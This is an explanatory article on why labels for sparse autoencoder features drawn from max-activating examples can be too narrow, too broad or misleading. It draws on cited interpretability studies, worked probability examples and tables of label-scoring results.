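# Why max-activating examples are an unreliable basis for labelling sparse autoencoder features

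## How is a sparse autoencoder feature labelled from its top examples?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites the language model's internal state at each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a sum of many components called features, only a few of which are above zero on any one token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or misspelt words. Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by breaking the network into understandable parts.

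Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without labels. The usual way to label a feature is to search a large body of text for the passages on which it takes its highest values, read them, and write down what they have in common. This description is the feature's label (many papers say "explanation" or "interpretation"), and the passages are its max-activating examples, or top examples. The method is quick and often works, but it also produces labels that fit the top examples and fail on much of the other text where the feature is active.

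### What the autoencoder computes

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons are poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no short phrase covers.

The autoencoder starts from x, the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one token. Its first half, the encoder, computes

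`f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)`

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row for each feature, b_enc holds one offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is a long list with one entry per feature, each of them zero or positive. That entry is the feature's activation on the token, and the feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original state:

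`x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec`

Each column of W_dec is one feature's fixed direction. The decoder scales each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds the constant b_dec.

Nothing so far makes the features sparse. Sparsity comes from the training objective, which in the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used is

`‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖`

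where d_i is the decoder column of feature i. The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt x. The second puts a price on every positive activation, and λ sets the price. Wherever switching a feature on would reduce the rebuilding error by less than the price, the better solution leaves it at zero, and for most features on most tokens that is the case. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model of 2024, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

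Another way to enforce sparsity is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values on each token, setting the rest to zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. But some features can fire often even if few fire on the average token. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a substantial fraction of features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and those are hard to interpret from their activations alone.

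### What a labeller sees

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts autoencoder features together with their labels and the text on which they fire. One of its features comes from layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and fires on 0.033% of tokens, or about one in three thousand. The site lists 59 contexts for it, a context being the short stretch of text around a token on which the feature's activation is read. Ten of them, with the firing word in italics, give the flavour:

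| Activation | Context |
|---|---|
| 49.69 | California is a classic *example* of what must change |
| 48.47 | first season is a shining *example* of why |
| 47.46 | He is a good *example* of that |
| 33.10 | As the second *example* shows, the ball slipped |
| 27.21 | provided many *examples* of cringe-inducing humor |
| 18.37 | lost its ability to lead by *example* |
| 15.81 | a clear *illustration* of developer greed |
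| 10.53 | In the *example* program, second and third lines |
| 8.18 | every historical *instance* of genocide |
| 5.08 | in one *instance* joined by one other |

In each of the 34 strongest contexts, the feature fires on the singular word "example". The plural first appears at an activation of 27.21, "illustration" at 15.81 and "instance" at 8.18. Neuronpedia labels the feature both "examples or instances of a concept or phenomenon" and "instances of the word 'example' in various contexts". These are different hypotheses, since the first fits "illustration" but not "lead by example" very well, and the second fits "lead by example" better than "illustration". The site also lists tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "illustrating", "examples" and "demonstrating". This list helps somewhat in choosing between the labels, though its highest entry is the meaningless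 string "wcsstore".

A labeller who follows the usual practice works from the top few rows.

### The procedure

Labelling begins with running a corpus of text through the model and recording the activation of every feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256. A feature that never fires on the corpus gets no examples and so no label. In one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9b model, 15% of the 131,000 features never fired.

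The researcher then sorts each feature's contexts by activation and keeps a small number from the top. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with contexts from the top 20. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 contexts per feature, ten from the top and five by a random draw that favours strong firings. The contexts are short. Tian and colleagues kept ten tokens on either side of the firing token, and Paulo and colleagues cut theirs to 32 tokens. Short contexts are quick to read, but they can leave out the text that made the feature fire. Tian and colleagues found that many features no longer fired on their own examples after the examples were shortened, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages.

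If there are only a few features, a person can then read the contexts and write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) instead used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and researchers later applied the same method to autoencoder features. The model that writes the label is called the explainer. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70b Instruct and showed it 40 contexts per feature, with the firing words between delimiters and their strengths after each context. They drew these contexts from the whole range of strengths, not just the top examples. The instructions asked for a concise description of what the examples share. They put the cost at $200 for a million features. Human readers could not come near that price, which largely explains why automated labelling took over.

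The last step is to score the label. According to *DECODE* (2026), researchers added this step because explainers are prone to write unfaithful descriptions. A second language model, the scorer, gets the label and a fresh set of contexts and predicts where the feature fires. The score reflects how well these predictions match the feature's actual activations. What counts as a good score depends on which contexts are used. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, and said such labels account for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour.

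Later studies can reuse a label without checking the examples behind it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with a known quirk from fine-tuning, ranked each model's features by activation, kept up to 150 of them, and fetched their labels from Neuronpedia. A language model then judged from the labels which features related to the quirk. Features without a label were not counted. In a set-up like this, nobody goes back to the contexts, so a wrong label affects the result as much as a right one.

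### Why researchers start at the top

The first reason is practical. According to Templeton and colleagues, a feature is inactive by default and its firings are what need to be understood, so random text is almost useless for labelling. The "example" feature above fires once per three thousand tokens, so forty random stretches of 32 tokens would contain, on average, fewer than one firing. A ranked list solves this and takes little compute, because a single pass over the corpus can collect the strongest contexts for every feature at once.

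A feature's meaning is also clearest in its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model than the one they were studying, to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features against a proposed label. It rated all the contexts with strong activations as highly consistent with the label. For their Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. They chose these four features because their meaning was straightforward, so this is a favourable case for labelling from top examples.

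Weak activations can look like noise. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. The token was Arabic 98% of the time when the feature's activation was above 5, but 25% of the time when the feature was barely active. They suggest that the autoencoder may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one, which would produce stray weak activations. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that weak activations can be noise. Their rule of keeping only the k largest values removes many small activations, and a feature's randomly chosen examples then look more alike.

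Bricken and colleagues add that larger activations change the model's predictions more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. This argument is strong for the one-layer model they studied, where a feature's effect on the predictions is close to linear. They concede that it rests on conjecture for larger models.

The noise argument is stronger for some features than for others. Stray firings on non-Arabic tokens may well be an artefact. But "instance" and "illustration" are near-synonyms of "example", and a monument in another city is plainly related to a famous bridge. If such firings belong to what the feature represents, a labeller who dismisses them as noise will choose a label that is too narrow.

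### Recall and precision of a label

A label can be treated as a rule that sorts contexts into those that fit it and those that don't. Judging the label means checking whether each context fits and whether the feature fires on it or stays at zero.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Label fits the context** | A | B |
| **Label does not fit** | C | D |

Recall, A / (A + C), is the share of the contexts where the feature fires that the label fits. Precision, A / (A + B), is the share of the contexts the label fits where the feature fires. A label that is too narrow loses recall, and one that is too broad loses precision. Gao and colleagues give an example of a label that is too broad, taken from OpenAI's work on neurons. The unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label covers every instance of "stop". Its recall is excellent because it fits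 every firing, but its precision is poor because the word also appears in many contexts where the unit doesn't fire.

Of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, 81% are in Arabic script, so the label "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. The label's precision is also below 100%, because in the random examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). A different Arabic feature fired on those instead.

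A list of top examples contains only contexts on which the feature fires, so all of them fall in the left-hand column. The list can show firings that a label misses. The label "instances of the word 'example'" fits 54 of Neuronpedia's 59 contexts and misses five. That fraction is not the label's recall, because a list that starts from the strongest firings is not a random sample of all firings. The list gives no information about B, however. GPT-2 could process the word "example" thousands of times without this feature firing, and none of those cases would appear among the 59 contexts.

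Papers on sparse autoencoder features use "sensitivity" for different quantities. When Paulo and colleagues write that labels from top examples have lower "sensitivity", they mean recall, so the label catches fewer of the feature's firings. Tian and colleagues use the word for the probability that a feature fires on text similar to its activating examples. This is much closer to precision, because it measures how well the feature detects a kind of text, whereas Paulo and colleagues measure how well the label detects the feature's firings. It is not precision itself, because Tian and colleagues use no label and instead have a language model write new passages that resemble the examples. Bricken and colleagues also treat the feature as the detector. Their "sensitivity" (when the context is present, the feature is usually on) corresponds to a label's precision, and their "specificity" (when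 the feature is on, the context is usually present) corresponds to its recall.

### Two flaws

Daniel Tan identified two flaws in labelling features from their top examples in *Activation Pattern SVD*, a short LessWrong post of 28 June 2024.

The correct pattern can be hard to infer from the top examples because several hypotheses may be likely given the same examples. For instance, in the sixteen contexts where the "example" feature activates most strongly, an adjective such as "classic", "shining", "eloquent", "good" or "blatant" always comes before the word. A reader of those sixteen could reasonably label the feature "the word 'example'", "an adjective followed by 'example'", or "holding something up as a striking case". Only contexts further down the list, such as "Here is an example:" (activation 20.70), count against the last two labels.

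The other flaw is that the top examples may be anomalous. Tan draws on a point from probability theory, that the most likely element of a distribution can look very different from its typical members. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nearly every actual sequence has around 60 heads. The analogy is loose, because top examples are the strongest activations and need not be probable. But extreme cases may still not resemble the rest, so a label based on a few of them can fail on the majority. Reading the examples more carefully would help with the first flaw but not this one, because even an accurate description of anomalous examples would mislabel the feature.

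Tan argues for both flaws without experiments. He calls the post a rough write-up of a thought experiment, and he proposes a remedy (factorising the table of all features' activations) and some tests that others might run. There was already some evidence for the second flaw in neurons. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2023 that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have only one if the reader looks only at the top examples, and that the other meanings appear at lower activations. They therefore had their human rater judge features and neurons on samples from eleven evenly spaced bands of activation strength.

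## Why is the right pattern hard to infer from a few strong examples?

Twenty passages that fit a label are weak evidence for it if they would have been about as likely under a rival label. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of drawing these examples if the first label is right, divided by the probability of drawing them if the rival is right. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds (how much more plausible the first label seemed before anyone looked at the examples) gives the odds after looking.

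### Chess or board games

Suppose the twenty strongest examples of a feature are all about chess. The feature might fire only on chess, or it might fire on all board games and most strongly on chess.

If it fires only on chess, all twenty examples are bound to be about chess. If it fires on all board games, other games could appear near the top, but not often, since chess produces the strongest activations. Say that 95% of top examples would still be about chess. The chance that all twenty are is then 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the likelihood ratio is

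`1 / 0.95^20 ≈ 2.8`

So twenty chess examples out of twenty are less than three times as likely under the "chess only" label as under "board games". A reader who initially thought "board games" was three times as likely as "chess only" should now be undecided.

Now suppose that the reader draws the twenty examples at random from everything on which the feature fires, and that under the board-games hypothesis 60% of those firings would be on chess. If all twenty are about chess again, the ratio is

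`1 / 0.60^20 ≈ 27,000`

which settles the matter. If the feature does fire on all board games, about eight of the twenty would be about something else, and a single passage on backgammon is enough to rule out the chess-only label. To get evidence as strong as this from the top of the list, at 95% chess, the reader would need about 200 examples, all of them about chess.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 95%. If only 80% of top examples would be about chess under the broader label, twenty chess examples favour the chess-only label by 87 to 1, and the usual practice works well enough. If all of them would be about chess, the ratio is exactly 1 and no number of top examples helps. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far one part of a pattern crowds out the rest at the top, which the top examples don't reveal. Real features do show this crowding.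 *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature responds to more than one concept and one dominates, methods that rely on top activations almost always recover only the dominant one.

### How labels miss

A single word that activates a feature can fit several patterns. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of Neuronpedia features by hand in *Semantic Regexes*. Some features respond to an exact string, some to every form of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring"), some to a category such as colours, and some to a word only when the passage is about a certain subject. A feature that fires on "Green" in "Green Party" could be any of these four types.

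Boggust and colleagues also measured how much a label depends on which examples the explainer sees. For five features in each layer of GPT-2 small, they had an explainer write five labels from different random samples of the feature's activating text. With a common prompt that marks the firing words in running text, the labels were never identical. With an older prompt that lists each token with its activation, they were identical 12% of the time. Some of this variation is only in wording, so the fairer figure is for the structured notation they propose, which leaves much less room for paraphrase. With that notation, the labels were identical 34% of the time.

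Paulo and colleagues report a real counterpart to the chess label, one that is too narrow. From the top examples of a feature in Gemma 2 9b, their explainer wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. From examples across the whole range of strengths, it wrote a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A scorer then used each label to predict which passages make the feature fire. On this test, which they call detection, guessing scores 0.5. The wider label scored 0.93 and the buffer label 0.74. Even the wider label may be inaccurate, because most of these words contain the letters "buff", and a feature for that string would explain "Buffy" better than the idea of separation does.

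A label that is too broad is harder to catch from a list of firings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a test of features with coffee-related labels on a set of coffee terms. The feature labelled "words related to coffee" fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica". *DECODE* describes a feature that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford", which all fit the label "words beginning with 'sta'". But the feature appears to skip "state", which has its own feature. An expert noticed this only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

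Other labels describe the subject of the passages correctly but don't identify the words on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label is about words that indicate direction, movement or progression, and most of the passages on which it fires mention motion. But when a scorer used the label to predict the feature's activation on each token, its predictions barely correlated with the real values (0.04). In one passage, the scorer predicted activation on "waited" but not on "to close down", where the feature fired.

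A label can also name the right token but leave out the kind of sentence it must appear in. Another of their labels reads "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature does fire on the word "is". The scorer did very well (0.9) at fuzzing, a test in which it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks are right. On detection it scored 0.43, worse than guessing. It rejected a passage containing "This is needed because", on which the feature fires, and accepted other sentences on which the feature doesn't fire.

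Some features fire on passages that have in common only what is likely to come next, which the reader may never see. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that causes the model to produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next. They could not find a simple description of its inputs, and the label scored 0.6 on detection. Such a description would have to cover everything that makes a word about reputation likely, whereas the effect on the output can be described in a phrase. They suggest labelling such features by that effect.

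### Reasoning, or the words that go with it

A random sample of firings would settle the chess question, because Go and backgammon turn up in ordinary text. Random sampling helps little when two properties almost always occur together. Boggust and colleagues found an example in a study where 24 AI experts read feature labels and wrote phrases that should make the feature fire or narrowly fail to. The label for a feature that fires on "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction, which it nearly always does. One participant relied on that detail and wrote "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a sentence that should not activate the feature, but the feature fired strongly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that top examples provide correlational, not causal, explanations of a unit's activation.

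The same confusion matters more when the label is "reasoning". Several groups have looked for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and have interpreted them as part of how the model reasons. But written reasoning is also full of words like "wait", "first" and "let's", and the features may be responding to those instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words. Its candidate features came from comparing two bodies of text rather than from reading top examples, but the inference has the same weakness.

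The researchers took 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets (one of hard mathematics problems, one of general questions) and 1,000 ordinary texts, all cut to 64 tokens. For each model, layer and dataset, they ranked the features by how much more strongly they fired on reasoning than on ordinary text, and kept the top 100. They found the tokens on which each feature fires most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, typically three tokens in 64. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the front, scattering them, or inserting short phrases, and classed each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

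In the fourteen main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) for 23% to 66%. In two models of the older Gemma 2 family, the insertions affected 43% to 56% of candidates, but the effect was large for only 8% at most.

For one layer of a Gemma 3 model, Ma and colleagues report a mean activation of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on reasoning text, which they describe as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so measured by the median, the inserted words closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. Words explain much of what these features do in that layer, though probably not everything.

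The features that did not respond to inserted words went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, used each feature's strongest reasoning examples to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of the reasoning examples that should not activate it. A passage counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of it. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

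Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The model classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. The result was the same for another 117 features from three other models.

Feature 13167 in a Gemma 3 model is typical. Its strongest examples are openings such as "First, I need to identify the core capabilities of AI", so a reader could reasonably label it "planning how to answer a question". But it also fires on "First, I need to remove the core of the apple" and "First, I need to catch my breath", so the better label is the phrase "First, I need to". Another feature in the same layer fires on a worked division of 17 candies between two children, but not when the same calculation appears without "I need to" and "I should".

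None of the 365 features passed, but this striking result is partly a product of the test. A feature had to fire reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on every imitation, and keep firing on every paraphrase, against an adversary with ten attempts. Three counterexamples prove that a label is inexact, but they don't measure how often it fails on text that people actually write. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. For example, "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" is classed as text without reasoning, though it begins a plan. Since no feature passed, it is also hard to know what a pass would look like. Ma and colleagues say that the results do not rule out features that mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread across many features.

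They also offer a reason why a sparse autoencoder would favour the cue. Write the model's state during reasoning as

`h = a v₁ + b g`

Here v₁ is a single direction for the cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning, and is spread at random over k − 1 other directions. A sparsity penalty of strength λ moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The cue has one coordinate to itself and keeps `max(a − λ/2, 0)`. The rest is divided among k − 1 coordinates with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), so the more directions there are, the more of them fall below the cut-off. The expected squared length that survives is at most

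`b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)`

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 other directions, u is 2.5. The cue keeps three quarters of its size, and at most 1.4% of the squared length of everything else remains.

This affects the prior odds, so if "planning an answer" and "the phrase 'First, I need to'" fit the examples equally well, a labeller has some reason to favour the phrase. It is not a strong reason, because the argument assumes that the autoencoder already has the right directions, all at right angles to one another, and leaves out how training finds them. Ma and colleagues present the argument only as motivation for their experiments.

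### What explainers leave out

*DECODE*, a system people use to check automatically written labels, names two of these errors. In "missed syntax", the label leaves out a surface pattern that the examples share, such as a common prefix or word fragment. In "missed context", it leaves out a shared topic, domain or tone. *DECODE* attributes both errors to the explainer. It attributes "noisy activation", where a feature's examples show no coherent pattern, to the autoencoder. "Incoherent splitting" covers cases like "sta" and "state".

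In the case study, three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours categorising features from one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9b. For each feature, they saw twenty examples, five from each quarter of the activation range, and labels from three different explainers. Each researcher gave a final category to between 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest.

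| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts classified 43% to 46% of the features as noisy and only 5% to 9% as failures of the explainer. On these figures, better prompts or explainers would fix the labels of fewer than one feature in ten, and most bad labels belong to features that have no good label.

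The split between missed syntax and missed context is not very reliable. Expert 1 found ten times as much missed context as missed syntax, and Expert 2 found the opposite. A classifier extrapolated these totals from two to six hand-labelled features per category. To check the labels, one of the developers and a language model judged 233 features again. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of a maximum of 1, with all five categories weighted equally, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. *DECODE* acknowledges that telling the two kinds of failure apart remains unreliable. One expert remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings, which suggests that people make the same mistake as the explainers.

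The noisy category is probably too large as well. A feature like the "reputation" one would look noisy to anybody reading its inputs, and *DECODE* mentions that such features may need their own category. An expert can miss a real pattern in twenty passages, so some of the features in that row may have patterns that are hard to infer and not be faults in the autoencoder.

### Would a better explainer solve it?

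A stronger model or a careful person might see the pattern that these explainers missed. Paulo and colleagues compared labels from two sizes of Llama 3.1, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from people. The table gives median scores. In the last column, the score is the correlation between the activations the scorer predicts for every token and the real values.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Token-by-token prediction |
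|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Scores improved on every test when the large Llama wrote the labels instead of the small one, but using Claude made almost no further difference. Human labels matched those from the large Llama and Claude on fuzzing and detection. They did better on token-by-token prediction, which demands the most precise label, so the models' labels could still improve there. But even the human score of 0.36 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

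The comparison has limits. People labelled only 100 features. Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompts on Llama, and think Claude might have done better with prompts of its own. The scores also depend on the scorer, and a weak one can give a good label a low score. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Still, the table shows that quite different labellers got similar scores when given the same kind of evidence.

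More recent results support this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that features' detection scores depended much more on which activating examples were drawn than on which of two explainer models was used. The measure was how well features keep their scores when one part of the labelling pipeline changes, where 1 means that every feature keeps its score and around 0 means that a score from one run is no guide to the next. Replacing the explainer (Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini) gave 0.75 in one language model and 0.85 in another, while keeping the explainer and redrawing the examples gave 0.18 and 0.07. Two of the three other tests showed the same ordering. The third, fuzzing, did not, but its scores were unreliable whichever part changed. Both explainers were small, cheap models, so these results are little evidence about the effect of a much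 better explainer.

The chess calculation suggests that if twenty examples favour one label by 2.8 to 1, even the most intelligent reader can't get stronger evidence from them. A better explainer can think of more hypotheses, which should help with missed syntax, where the explainer overlooks a pattern that is in the examples. It may also have better prior odds, for instance because it knows that features often respond to strings and stock phrases. But it can't recover a distinction that the examples don't contain.

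A capable explainer could instead gather new evidence, as Gemini did in the reasoning study, by writing text for which the rival labels make different predictions and running the model to see whether the feature fires. One of the three experts in the *DECODE* case study also asked for a way to type in a sentence and see whether the feature responds, because rereading the fixed list of examples could not answer all their questions.

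## Why can the strongest examples be unlike the usual ones?

The twenty strongest of a feature's firings come from the top end of its activation distribution. They will resemble the thousands of weaker ones only if the feature fires strongly and weakly on the same kinds of text, and sorting by strength does not guarantee that.

Tan's comparison with a coin is clearer with a more lopsided coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Any one sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences and only one without tails, so exactly 90 heads comes up 13% of the time, and 100 heads about once in 38,000 attempts. Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the sequences that together have nearly all of the probability. The most likely sequence is not in this set,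 and somebody who studied only that sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

A feature's highest activations are usually among its rarest, and its most common ones tend to be weak. How different the top examples look from the rest depends on what the feature fires on at each strength.

### A rare concept at the top of the list

Suppose that a feature fires 10,000 times in a corpus. On 9,500 occasions the text is about concept A, and the activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. On the other 500 it is about concept B, and the mean is 3. The expected numbers of firings stronger than t are

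`A: 9,500 · exp(−t)`

`B: 500 · exp(−t/3)`

These add up to 20 when t is about 9.7, with A contributing 0.6 and B contributing 19.4. So about 19 of the top 20 examples are about B, although B makes up only 5% of the firings and 14% of the total activation (1,500 out of 11,000). A labeller who reads the top 20 would label the feature "B", which would describe those examples accurately but have a recall of only 5%.

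Reading further down the list helps, but slowly:

| Examples read from the top | Share about B |
|---|---|
| 20 | 97% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 22% |
| All 10,000 | 5% |

The ratio of B to A among firings of strength t is proportional to exp(2t/3), so B outnumbers A among strong enough firings, however rare B is overall. A larger corpus therefore makes the problem worse for a labeller who still reads only the top 20 examples. With 100,000 firings in the same proportions, the expected number of A examples in the top 20 falls from 0.6 to 0.006.

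The result depends on how much stronger B is. If both concepts had a mean of 1, one of the top 20 examples would be about B, which is the right proportion. If B's mean were 1.5, about six would be about B, and if it were 2, about thirteen. Either list would show the reader that the feature responds to two things. At a mean of 3, the list looks consistent, so the reader has no reason to look further.

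Random sampling, by contrast, can miss B. A random sample of 40 firings contains no B examples 13% of the time (0.95^40), and exactly one 27% of the time. So in two samples out of five, the reader sees either no examples of B or a single one that they could easily dismiss as a stray. The resulting label, "A", has 95% recall but leaves out the concept on which the feature fires most strongly.

Bricken and colleagues' method of sampling from evenly spaced bands of activation strength falls between the two. In the mixture, the strongest of the 10,000 activations would be around 20. Sampling equally from eleven equal bands between 0 and 20 would give a sample that is about 69% B. The reader would almost certainly notice both concepts but would get their proportions badly wrong. Sampling equally from activation deciles would keep the proportions right, with B making up about 5% of the sample,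 because each decile holds the same number of firings.

### Outliers at the first token

B was at least a concept. In some models, the strongest activations may have nothing to do with what the text is about.

Many language models produce internal states with enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values, called massive activations, can be almost the same whatever the input. They are tied to attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how far these outliers dominate the middle layers of ten models, and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the internal states lay along a single direction.

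An autoencoder has to rebuild the outliers along with everything else. Take an outlier of size s along a direction v. One feature that points along v can rebuild it with an activation of s. So can two features tilted by an angle θ to opposite sides of v, each with an activation of

`s / (2 cos θ)`

because their sideways parts cancel. An autoencoder that keeps the k largest activations pays nothing for their size, so its training objective doesn't favour either solution, and there are infinitely many others. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, and found that each run rebuilt the outlier direction from a different set of 38 to 106 features, about 1% of the total.

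When GPT-2 features were ranked by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions, on average 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A penalty on activation size, like the one in Templeton and colleagues' training objective, favours the single aligned feature, because the tilted pair incurs a total penalty of s/cos θ. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart in another run from 6% to 95%.

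Features have very large activations on outlier tokens. In autoencoders with 64 active features per token, trained on GPT-2 and two other models, about 63 of the 64 features that fired on an outlier token were partly aligned with the outlier direction. In the middle layers of another model, Qwen3-8B, about 0.8% of tokens had internal states more than twenty times as long as the median token's, or roughly one token in each of the 128-token texts that Delisle and Tan used. If 63 features shared an outlier of that size equally, and each had a cosine of 0.1 with the outlier direction, each would need an activation roughly three times the length of an ordinary token's whole state. If one of them also fired on an ordinary subject, such as football, its top twenty examples would probably all be outlier tokens.

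Delisle and Tan did not test that prediction, because they rank features by importance, not contexts by activation. They tested labels for the 100 most important features in eight models and for 100 random ones. The explainer was given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A scorer then had to distinguish contexts on which the feature fires from random ones on which it doesn't. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a firing context above a non-firing one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, alternated as explainer and scorer.

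| Model | Most important, Qwen explains | Random, Qwen explains | Most important, Mistral explains | Random, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With Qwen as explainer, the labels of the most important features in the first three models were about as good as guesses. With Mistral as explainer, the gap shrank a lot in GPT-2 but stayed wide in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the choice of models accounts for part of it. When Delisle and Tan removed the outlier direction before training and added it back afterwards, the scores of the most important features in those three models rose to between 0.70 and 0.74. This is good evidence that the outliers, rather than the features' importance, made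 them hard to label.

Llama is an exception, and its results probably make the method look better than it is. Its outlier is at the first token of the text, and 62 features fire almost only there. Each excerpt given to the scorer contained the token in question and up to 32 tokens before it, so the excerpt for a first token was one token long. Such an excerpt is easy to recognise, so a good score on these features shows little about labelling features of ordinary text.

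Leaving out the first token fixes the problem in some models. It cut the outlier direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. The share was still 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because these models have outliers at other positions too. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the start-of-text marker, leaving out the first token lowered the share only from 98% to 91%.

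Several published autoencoders already guard against this problem. Google's Gemma Scope and the Llama Scope collection exclude start tokens, and OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 rescale each token's state to a common length. Outliers are therefore much less likely to appear among the strongest examples for their features. The risk is highest for autoencoders that researchers train themselves on unfiltered activations, with a rule that limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate.

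### Are the weak firings noise?

If a feature's weaker activations were noise, a label that fits only the strong ones would lose little. The most careful early evidence for this view comes from Bricken and colleagues, who grouped each unit's activations into bands by strength. One of them, without knowing which units were features and which were neurons, formed a hypothesis about each unit and scored how well each band agreed with it. He scored 412 bands across 162 units. The median band from a feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0. Within features, the stronger bands fitted the hypothesis better than the weaker ones.

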